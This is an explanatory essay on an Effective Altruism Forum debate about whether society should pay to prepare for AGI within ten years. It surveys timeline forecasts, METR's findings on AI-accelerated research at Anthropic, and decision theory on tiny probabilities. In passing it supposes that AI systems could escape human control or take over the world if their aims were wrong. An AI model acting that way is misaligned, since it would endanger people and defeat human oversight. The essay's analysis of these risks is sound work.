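# Should society pay to prepare for AGI within ten years, even if it is unlikely?

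## The claim and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several large companies are trying to build it, and guesses about when they might succeed range from a few years from now to too far off to plan for. Some well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, worry that people might lose control of such systems, and that at worst this might cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of humanity.

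Some people argue that society as a whole should spend at least something on preparing for AGI that arrives within ten years ("early AGI"). In their view, this is true even if the chance of early AGI is a few per cent or less, and even if a particular donor would do more good by giving to another cause. Preparing could mean researching how to keep such systems under control, testing the models that companies already sell, or drawing up government plans in advance.

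The claim took roughly this form in January 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. They habitually look for the single best cause, and much of the exchange went wrong, or at least became repetitive, because some of them were debating which cause was best while others were asking whether the problem deserved any attention at all.

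### Chappell's argument

Richard Yetter Chappell, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Miami, opened the exchange on 8 January with *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (Chappell, 2026). He complained that when other philosophers confidently dismiss the risk from AI, he often cannot tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it is not negligible. He therefore set out what he called an "ultra-minimal" argument and asked doubters which premise they reject.

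He starts from the premise that humanity will sooner or later develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI well beyond human ability. He argues that nothing in principle rules it out and that nobody should assume politics or social resistance will stop it. He also argues that nobody can be confident ASI is more than a decade away, and that a reasonably uncertain person should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years, which implies at least the same chance within ten.

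The next premise is that people cannot be confident that humanity would long survive the arrival of ASI. Chappell also thinks humanity might lose its power gradually even if progress is slow, so the danger does not depend on a sudden leap in what machines can do.

The last premise is that society should not neglect credible near-term risks of human extinction or disempowerment, and that such risks call for urgent investigation and investment in precautions. He writes that a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive "easily qualifies" as such a risk. He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precaution, and in a footnote he leaves open what form these should take.

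Chappell's argument rests on few assumptions. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines a fuller case in order to look for holes in it. That case begins with the claim that any given superhuman system will probably be "goal-directed", and supports it with several reasons, each open to dispute. Chappell doesn't commit himself to any of this. But he says almost nothing about how ASI would do the damage, and "we can't be confident that we would survive" is compatible with a 50% chance of disaster or a 2% chance. His 1% is also only the chance of arrival, so if one arrival in ten ended in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.1%. The argument can show that the problem deserves a budget, but it is too loose to establish how big that budget should be.

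Chappell does not derive the 1% either. He treats it as the lowest probability an uncertain person should assign, because not knowing what will happen is no reason to feel safe. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives a name to the opposite view, that because the situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. That reasoning is plainly bad, but rejecting it does not establish the 1% figure, since a person can be very unsure about AI and still put the chance of ASI by 2031 at one in a thousand.

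### The objector's three replies

The most persistent critic in the comments, an AI researcher who writes as "fergusq", replied the next day with three objections. The first was that the probability is far lower than Chappell supposes. Fergusq argued that ASI might arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any single decade is very small, "way less than 1%", unless evidence raises it, and fergusq saw hardly any such evidence. In fergusq's view, language models lack abilities that AGI would require, such as judging what they cannot yet do and then learning it efficiently, so progress in language models is not progress towards AGI. The second objection was that the problem is not neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already work on it. The third was that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist.

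Only the probability reply led to a long argument. Chappell answered that ASI is more likely to come in a decade like this one, which has already seen surprising progress and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in a decade without either. Fergusq replied that most of the underlying ideas are old, and that the only major innovation of the past ten years is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Fergusq added that having already taken many steps does not imply that few remain.

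Fergusq's historical example was Ada Lovelace. In 1843 Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. Computing must have seemed to be moving incredibly fast, and yet a century passed before engineers completed ENIAC, an early general-purpose electronic computer, in 1945. (The passage that fergusq quotes also warns of the opposite error: people who find that they have overrated a new subject tend to react by undervaluing it.)

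Chappell replied that Lovelace should have thought her own time more likely than an arbitrary decade to see continued rapid progress, even while being about 99% sure that the work would soon hit an obstacle. He wrote that saying something will happen and saying it has a credible chance of happening, above 1%, are "very different claims". Fergusq agreed that Lovelace should have allowed a credible chance of rapid progress, but did not accept that the same reasoning applies to ASI, which would be the most extreme progress imaginable.

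By then the disagreement had narrowed to whether present techniques are relevant to ASI at all. Fergusq thought that ASI requires something else entirely, which is unlikely to be discovered now. Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why anyone should be close to certain about such a hard question when other capable people disagree. Fergusq considered this an appeal to authority. Yarrow Bouchard, who joined later, added that people use the same call for humility to defend belief in UFOs, and that ten years without AGI would not prove a 2% estimate wrong.

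Bouchard came to the thread with a settled view. A month earlier, in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) had hoped that a crash in AI investment would prompt soul-searching in the movement. The point about refutation is still sound, but it applies equally to low forecasts. Ten years without AGI would not show that 0.002% had been a better estimate than 2%. A government that spends nothing to prepare for early AGI is acting on a low estimate, even if no one has stated it.

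Chappell wrote about ASI, but the commenters confused it with AGI throughout the dispute. Fergusq quoted a definition of AGI from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by Bengio and many others. The report defines AGI as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and distinguishes it from "general-purpose AI", a category that already includes some of today's systems. Any ASI would also count as AGI, so early AGI is at least as likely as early ASI, and may be more likely. Fergusq's argument that ASI must be far away because it is "the ultimate form of AI" is therefore weaker when applied to AGI, which only has to match people.

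### The position in between

Mathers stated the limited form of the claim on 23 January, in a comment to fergusq. He strongly agrees that AGI probably will not arrive within ten years, but he thinks the chance is above 1% and admits that he does not know how he would prove this to a sceptic. His rough calculation, with deliberately cautious inputs, gives 0.5%, which he still finds worth worrying about.

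He thinks that for society as a whole, spending some resources on the risk of early AGI is "likely optimal", and no sillier than many other things that are obviously good. But he says he does not know how much of the effective altruism movement's money, if any, should go to AI safety. Effective altruists are looking for the single best thing to do, and many worthwhile things fail that test. He gives his own money to animal welfare, and works on AI-related questions, including forecasting, because people pay more for that work.

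A reader might give this slightly less weight because it comes from someone who earns part of his income from AI-related work. But he discloses that himself, and he donates to other causes.

Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million and said he knew of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggested otherwise. At that level of risk, he rejected Chappell's word "urgent", at least for additional effort, but he "very much" agreed that there should be some investigation and some precautions. His figure is for extinction, while Chappell's 1% is for the arrival of a technology, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, his agreement suggests that people can accept the bare claim while disagreeing widely about probability.

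Fergusq offered the second and third replies to show that AI safety is not a good cause for effective altruists to focus on, even if the chance of AGI within a decade were 1%. Mathers could accept that and still hold that society should pay to prepare. The reply that nothing useful can be done yet threatens his view more than the other does, because if it is true, society's spending would achieve nothing.

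### Hedges, expected value and percentage points

The spending Mathers has in mind is a hedge, which pays off mainly if an unlikely event happens. Those who hedge don't believe the event will happen, just as a hospital that buys a back-up generator doesn't expect a long power cut.

The usual way to decide whether a hedge is worth its price is to calculate its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the hospital faces a 1% chance each year of a power cut that would do $5 million of damage. Its expected loss is 1% of $5 million, or $50,000 a year. If a generator would lower the chance of that damage to 0.2%, it would save 0.8% of $5 million, or $40,000 a year on average. It would therefore be worth buying if it costs $30,000 a year, but not if it costs $60,000. The generator will stand idle in nearly every year, but that doesn't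 mean the hospital was wrong to buy it.

The fall from 1.0% to 0.2% is a fall of 0.8 percentage points, or 80% of the original risk. These two measures are easy to confuse, and when the risk is small, the resulting error can be enormous. A programme that removes 10% of a 1% risk lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which is the figure to use in the calculation.

### What the claim does not say

A person can accept the claim without believing that AGI is near. Mathers accepts it, though he expects no AGI within ten years. Evidence that early AGI is improbable weakens his position only if it makes the probability so low that preparing is no longer worth the cost.

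The claim also does not imply that any particular person should work on AI or donate to people who do. The individual in this debate is a donor or worker who wants to do as much good as possible with their next donation or year of work. Whether a household should store food or change its savings in case AGI arrives is a separate question about self-protection.

The claim does not require huge spending. Chappell's premises specify no amount, Mathers says only "some resources", and Grilo wants some precaution but denies that more is urgent. A case for very large spending would have to show how much the money lowers the risk and what that reduction is worth, and neither follows from a 1% chance that AGI arrives.

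### The premises

Chappell asked his critics which premise they reject. For the claim about society, they can choose from these:

1. The chance of AGI within ten years, though it may be small, is not negligible.
2. A chance of that size, perhaps one in a hundred, is not too small to act on.
3. Lowering the risk of catastrophe, even by a small fraction of a percentage point, is worth a substantial sum.
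4. Society can have good reason to pay for something that is not the best use of one person's next donation or working year.
5. Present spending leaves worthwhile preparation without money.
6. More money could buy preparation that works, and at least some of it is better bought now than later.
7. The same reasoning gives sensible answers elsewhere, both for rare disasters that society already pays to guard against and for alarms that came to nothing.

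## How likely AGI is within ten years

Mathers arrived at his 0.5% chance of AGI within ten years by roughly the following method, which requires almost no knowledge of AI. He supposed a 25% chance of AGI in the next hundred years. Spread evenly over ten decades, that gives 2.5% for the coming decade. He then divided that by five to be cautious.

His reasons for the 25% are just as general: AGI would break no known law of nature, technology can change enormously within decades (he compares flight in 1900 with flight in 1960), and companies are about to spend trillions of dollars on AI. He concedes that 25% may be far too high, because forecasting technology a century ahead is very hard, but adds that it could also be too low.

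### Dividing a century into decades

Most people who follow AI have reasons to think AGI is more likely in some decades than in others, and those reasons support both earlier and later dates. Giving each decade the same probability suits someone who has no such reasons.

AGI may depend on several discoveries that have to come one after another. If so, early arrival is much less likely than an even split suggests, because all of them would have to fall within the same ten years. Suppose two are missing, and each is equally likely to come at any moment once researchers have the one before it. If the chance of AGI over the century is still 25%, the chance in the first decade is about 0.4%. With three missing discoveries, it is about 0.08%. Mathers' fivefold cut therefore has much the same effect as assuming two big discoveries are still to come. Fergusq, who thinks AGI needs something entirely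 different from language models, could reasonably go lower.

Chappell, by contrast, gives a reason to think AGI is more likely in the coming decade. He imagines someone at the end of history listing the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before artificial superintelligence, and he finds it incredible to deny that the present would be on the list. He is probably right, but that alone doesn't show how much to raise the probability.

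The growth in AI spending is a better reason to favour the near future. Spending has been growing far faster than the economy, which can't continue for a century. If AGI mostly needs more computing power and researchers' time, it is most likely to arrive while both are growing fastest. Giving the coming decade three times the weight of each later one raises its share of the 25% from 2.5% to about 6%.

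An estimate as high as 10% within a decade needs evidence about AI, or the judgement of people who know it well. Not knowing when AGI will come isn't enough, because the same reasoning would give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a complete breakdown of the financial system. Ten independent possibilities of that kind would imply a 65% chance of at least one every decade, and such events have been rarer than that.

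### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at prediction). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it is that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This standard is demanding, so AGI in a looser sense could arrive some years before the panel agreed that it existed.

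The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert thinks there is a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. This estimate is crude because the medians answer separate questions, and the ten-year window ends in 2036, three years earlier. A fair estimate for AGI by 2036 is perhaps 10% to 15%.

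The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

How a question is worded can matter as much as who answers it. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to a question that made panellists choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute later revised its report after criticism of how it had framed such a question, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

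A larger survey shows the same problem more starkly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines will outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that science continues without disruption. When the question was when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two questions describe nearly the same achievement, yet the answers are decades apart. The survey also predates most of the AI models now in use.

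Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, have moved furthest. Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI there fell from about 50 years to about five, according to a chart that the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The site's questions use short lists of tests as stand-ins for AGI, so the forecasts are at best for something that resembles it. One list combines a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) with ambiguous sentences, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Critics point out that a company could train a system just for those tests. Defenders reply that nobody has bothered to, and that a single system that passed them all could probably do much else.

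Ord forecasts when "transformative" AI will arrive, meaning AI that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong aims. His median is 2038, but he gives an 80% chance that it arrives in three to 100 years. He thinks everyone's estimate should be about that broad.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes some of the shortest timelines to AGI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That December its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier and made explicit its assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

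In November the forecasters changed their minds again. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger TheZvi, reports that they now expect AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, and that they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved his median for the research milestone from about 2030 to 2027. TheZvi takes the danger very seriously, but still thinks 2027 is less likely than not for that milestone and worries that some people are overreacting.

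| Forecast | Published figure | Rough chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 | 10% to 15% |
| Grace and colleagues, every task, 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | about 30% |
| Grace and colleagues, every occupation, 2023 | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | just under 10% |
| Ord in Forethought, 2026 | median 2038 | a little under 50% |
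| AI Futures Project in TheZvi, November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a slowdown | higher still |

The figures in the right-hand column are interpolated, except in the last row, where the published figure already sets a minimum. All of these forecasts are far above 0.5%. People who find AGI silly may be less inclined to answer long questionnaires about it, which could make the numbers too high, but only a very lopsided sample would turn 0.5% into 10%.

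### Evidence from 2026

The biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November change was a report from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses, much less confidently, that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI helping with the research.

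Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi concedes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was one jump, with a model called Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, though he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

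In informal polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's cautions, that the benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up.

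METR also measures the longest software tasks, by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May METR added an early version of Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, so most of the expected gain came more than seven months early. However, a model can do well on these software tasks and still fail at ordinary office work. By November, METR staff were warning that the abilities most useful for AI research had also become harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

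If Anthropic's pace has doubled and stays doubled, the next ten years will bring as much progress as twenty years at the old rate. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 at the old rate would now expect it in 2038. But nobody knows what benchmark score would amount to AGI, or whether the benchmarks measure the abilities AI still lacks.

### The case for a much lower number

Fergusq thinks current methods lack abilities that AGI needs. The most important is continual learning, which means picking up lasting new skills from experience, as a new employee does, instead of learning only during training. Fergusq argues that current algorithms lack this ability altogether, so making the models bigger can't supply it. Fergusq cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up present methods would not be enough for AGI. Fergusq also notes that an October 2025 update to the International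 AI Safety Report, by Bengio and others, acknowledged that AI systems keep improving on standard tests but succeed less often on realistic workplace tasks.

Others doubt that the world around the technology will change quickly. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said in January 2026 that many people had lengthened their forecasts after seeing how uneven AI's performance is, and that enormous real-world inertia would delay complete social change (HotNews.ro, *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). Events since then have made his comment about forecasts look dated. His point about inertia still stands, but it concerns how quickly society would change after AGI more than when AGI arrives.

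The argument about missing abilities is a good reason to reject the shortest forecasts, but ten years is a long time in this field. Ord points out that nine years ago there were no large language models and no Transformers. If AGI needs another invention of that size, a decade could be enough time for someone to make it and for companies to build on it, and they now have far more money to spend on the search. Someone can believe that present methods won't suffice and still see a 1% or 5% chance that a sufficient method is found by 2036.

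One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 much lower, at "much less than 1 in 10,000". The critic argues, in part, that *AI 2027* relied on a model whose crucial inputs were its authors' intuitive guesses, so its outputs are guesses too.

The same complaint applies to the AI Futures Project's newer method, as a simplified version shows. Kokotajlo guessed in August 2026 that AI already made coding at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace the human programmers once the speed-up reached 20-fold. Growing from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so AI would reach that target in spring 2028. If the present speed-up is only 4%, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Even a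 huge error about the present speed-up therefore moves the date by only two years. The date depends almost entirely on the assumption that the gain keeps doubling at that rate until AI reaches the target, and that target is only automated coding, which falls well short of AGI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broader objection in 2024 that a stated probability of human extinction caused by AI is a personal judgement expressed as a number. In their view, forecasters have neither past cases to count, as an insurer does with accidents, nor a well-tested theory to calculate from, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's path. Because the event is unique, nobody can establish who is good at such judgements either. Most of this applies to AGI's arrival too.

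Forecasters can at least test themselves on shorter-term questions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who predicted AI's progress for 2025 were about right on benchmarks and too low on companies' revenue. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Expecting this so soon did not stop them from making sensible one-year forecasts. That counts only modestly in their favour, because a good record over one year is weak evidence of accuracy over a decade that might contain something unprecedented.

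The objection from uncertainty is that nobody knows in detail what AGI needs or how long that will take to find. This also counts heavily against an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Anyone who gives AGI a 25% chance this century but only a 0.01% chance in the coming decade must think that decade nearly 280 times less likely to bring AGI than an average later one. They could avoid this by giving the whole century a tiny chance too, but either position requires the detailed knowledge that the critic says nobody has.

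### Experts, companies and investors

Mathers relies partly on the fact that serious scientists and successful companies think AGI might come soon. Fergusq objects that companies have a financial incentive to say so. He or she argues that OpenAI could go bankrupt if it doesn't deliver, and that even Microsoft's and Google's shares might crash if the companies admitted that AGI was far away.

Mathers agrees that the companies probably exaggerate and sometimes fool themselves. He still gives their statements some weight, because they work at the front of the field and would lose all credibility if they overpromised too often. METR's report helps a little, because the conclusions no longer come only from Anthropic. But Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, and it decided what METR could publish. During the same weeks, Anthropic's chief executive was calling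 for the industry to slow down. That would be an unusual way to advertise, though a determined sceptic could still see it as advertising.

Mathers thinks investment in AI is some evidence about the odds of AGI, because investors risk their own money and he doubts that many would do so for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a big return. Fergusq has met such investors and says that many don't understand the technology and some are "just happy to get rid of their money". I think fergusq could make a stronger objection, which is that investors can get rich from AI products that fall far short of AGI. Mathers admits that investors may not take the talk of AGI seriously, so their investment is better evidence that AI will be useful than that AGI is near.

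Fergusq objects that relying on scientists' views is an appeal to authority. Mathers replies that a person's own judgement of arguments is fallible too, so some weight should go to the possibility that the experts are right. Bouchard brings up UFOs and also points out that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI. Mathers answers that supernatural claims conflict with basic science, while AGI does not. He also notes that even well-known sceptics have given fairly short timelines, with Yann LeCun estimating about ten years and Gary Marcus ten to twenty.

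Even slight deference to experts can greatly raise a skeptic's estimate. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 0.01%, but allows a 5% chance that the expert panel, which puts it at 10%, understands the question better than they do. Their overall estimate should be 95% of 0.01% plus 5% of 10%, or about 0.5%. To stay below 0.1%, they would have to allow less than a 1% chance that the panel understands the question better. That is a very harsh judgment of a panel that includes leading AI scientists and people with strong forecasting records, even though Bouchard is right that AGI forecasters have not earned the trust that climate scientists have.

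### From AGI to catastrophe

The chance of a catastrophe from early AGI is the product of two chances:

chance of catastrophe = chance of early AGI × chance of catastrophe if early AGI arrives

If each factor is 10%, the result is 1%. If the chance of early AGI is instead 0.5%, as Mathers estimates, and the other factor stays at 10%, the result is 0.05%, or one in two thousand. The 10% for early AGI comes from the cautious end of the surveys, while Mathers' estimate uses almost no evidence about AI.

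Forecasters have even less evidence for the second factor. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median probability of about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). Three-quarters of the people who made forecasts for 2025 gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, but Epoch AI describes the whole group as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

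Individual researchers give far higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026) cites two in a note. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Williams' figure already includes the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives in time, so multiplying it by a chance of early AGI would count that uncertainty twice.

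A second factor of 10% is about double the researchers' median and well below the estimates of the most alarmed individuals. Using 5% would halve the two results, to 0.5% and 0.025%. There is some reason to go above the median. The survey question was about advanced AI whenever it comes, and people would be less prepared for AGI within ten years than for AGI in fifty. Also, a catastrophe need not kill everyone.

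Grilo guesses that the chance of extinction over the next decade is one in ten million. If early AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, his guess implies at most a one-in-a-million chance that its arrival would lead to extinction within the decade. If early AGI has a 0.5% chance, that limit rises to one in 50,000. Someone who agrees with Grilo can therefore accept the surveys' forecasts of when AGI will arrive and still disagree with most of the people surveyed about what it would do.

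## Whether a one-in-a-hundred chance is too small to act on

By the rough figures above, the risk of a catastrophe from early AGI is 1%, or 0.05% if Mathers is right about how unlikely early AGI is. Someone could accept either figure and still refuse to act on it, because people who always act on small chances of enormous losses are easy to exploit.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned this worry into a short dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued that the chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it wise to bet on God. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet. Pascal still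 refuses. He doubts that the man has so much money, and the bigger the promise, the less he believes it.

The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any number of extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a million billion) that this is true and that the mugger will deliver. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for Pascal's wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal would therefore give up one day for an expected gain of 100. He finds no mistake in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet.

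The mugger can name any prize he likes, so a big enough promise will always outweigh Pascal's doubts unless Pascal says that the chance is exactly zero or that it shrinks as fast as the prize grows. Philosophers call a way of deciding "fanatical" if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes settle every choice. Maximising expected value is fanatical when there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. It is still the core of the prevailing theory of rational choice, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unlimited value as one of four major challenges to that theory.

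A 1% chance is 100 trillion times as large as Pascal's chance, and even a 0.05% chance is five trillion times as large. The AGI estimates also have some support besides the word of the person asking for money, though much of it is weak, as the previous section showed. About eight billion people are already alive, so nobody has to invent the stakes.

The comparison with the mugger is fairer when people defend AI spending by multiplying a minute chance of success by trillions of people who might live in the future. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* updates Bostrom's story with a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint and appeals to the tiny chance that buying it will improve humanity's long-term future. Society doesn't need this argument to justify preparing for AGI if the preparation is worth the cost for people alive today.

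It is hard to draw a line between sensible and fanatical bets. Beckstead and Thomas (*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, 2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years, with the probability again multiplied by 0.999, and so on. Each swap seems worth making. But after 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in a billion trillion of getting any extra life, and dies that night.

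Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to judge such bets, and they find none of them attractive. Under a "reckless" theory, one should accept the last ticket. Under a "timid" theory, one should at some point refuse a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. But the chance of the ticket working falls to 1% after about 4,600 swaps, less than a tenth of the way through, so someone can refuse the last ticket and still take a 1% chance seriously.

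Some people hesitate to act even on a 1% chance. In an example from *Expected Value Fanaticism*, one charity is certain to save one life, while another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, or ten on average. A donor might prefer the first, but few people would say the second is worth nothing.

### Ignoring chances below a threshold

One way to stop the mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes several proposed thresholds. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the increase in a man's daily chance of dying between the ages of 37 and 47. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks that people can reasonably choose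 different thresholds. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he argues that people who always maximise expected utility will sometimes needlessly take gambles that almost certainly leave them poor and close to death.

A 1% risk of catastrophe is 100 times Buffon's threshold, and a 0.05% risk is five times that threshold. Grilo's guess of one in ten million for human extinction is below the two older thresholds but far above Monton's, so if Grilo is right, only the older two could justify ignoring the risk.

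The main difficulty is that anyone can split a risk into parts that are each below the threshold. The man in Buffon's own example, who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day, has about a 3.6% chance of dying within the year and would be foolish not to make a will. A 1% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 365,000 a day, so a government that considered only each day's risk could ignore it for the whole decade. A risk can also be split by cause. If a catastrophe has a 0.05% chance of happening and ten equally likely causes, the chance from each cause is 1 in 20,000.

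In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects that people who ignore improbable possibilities will choose differently depending on how someone describes the world. If they ignore every risk below some probability, they will also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one below that threshold, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds.

Kosonen discusses a fix that groups together all outcomes that are equally good or bad. Every route to the same catastrophe would then count as one outcome, with its full 1% chance. But people who ignore small chances can still end up, through a series of trades, paying for something they could have kept for free. A threshold also doesn't eliminate fanaticism, because a large enough prize can still dominate every choice if its probability is just above the threshold.

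### The chance that a programme makes the difference

The number to compare with a threshold is usually the chance that a programme would prevent a catastrophe, rather than the 1% risk of the catastrophe itself. A programme that removes a tenth of a 1% risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the risk is 0.05%, the same programme has a 1 in 20,000 chance, which is half of Buffon's threshold. If it removes just a hundredth of that risk, the chance is 1 in 200,000, which Condorcet would ignore as well. Buffon would therefore worry about a catastrophe as likely as Mathers estimates, but might not fund a programme against it.

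Ordinary safety measures also guard against unlikely harms. A seat belt is very unlikely to save the driver's life on any one trip, but drivers wear one on every trip because the chances add up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies a sacrifice of any size for one-in-a-million odds of a very large payoff. That limit on the analogy is fair, because putting on a belt takes almost no effort. The habit therefore supports cheap precautions against unlikely disasters much better than expensive ones.

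The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Pascal's mugging* makes a similar comparison with voting. One vote hardly ever decides an election, but people don't usually think voters have fallen for a mugger's trick.

Kosonen's asteroid example shows how a group can fail when everyone considers only their own small chance of success. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and many separate defence systems could fire at it. Each has a tiny chance of hitting it, but together they would almost certainly succeed. If every operator treats their own chance as zero, nobody fires and the asteroid hits Earth.

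The operators could avoid this by asking whether they have a good chance together. Kosonen points out that, awkwardly, what one operator ought to do then depends on whether other systems exist, even if they are far away and the operator can't influence them. This is less awkward for a government, because it decides on the whole set of defences at once. When society considers preparing for AGI, what matters is how much all the projects together would lower the risk. If even that reduction is minute, grouping the projects doesn't answer the objection that the chance is too small to act on.

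### When many risks have a 1% chance

A finance minister could accept everything so far and still refuse to pay for preparation, because there may be dozens of disasters with a 1% chance, as well as many problems that are more likely and need money now. Funding all of them could bankrupt the country.

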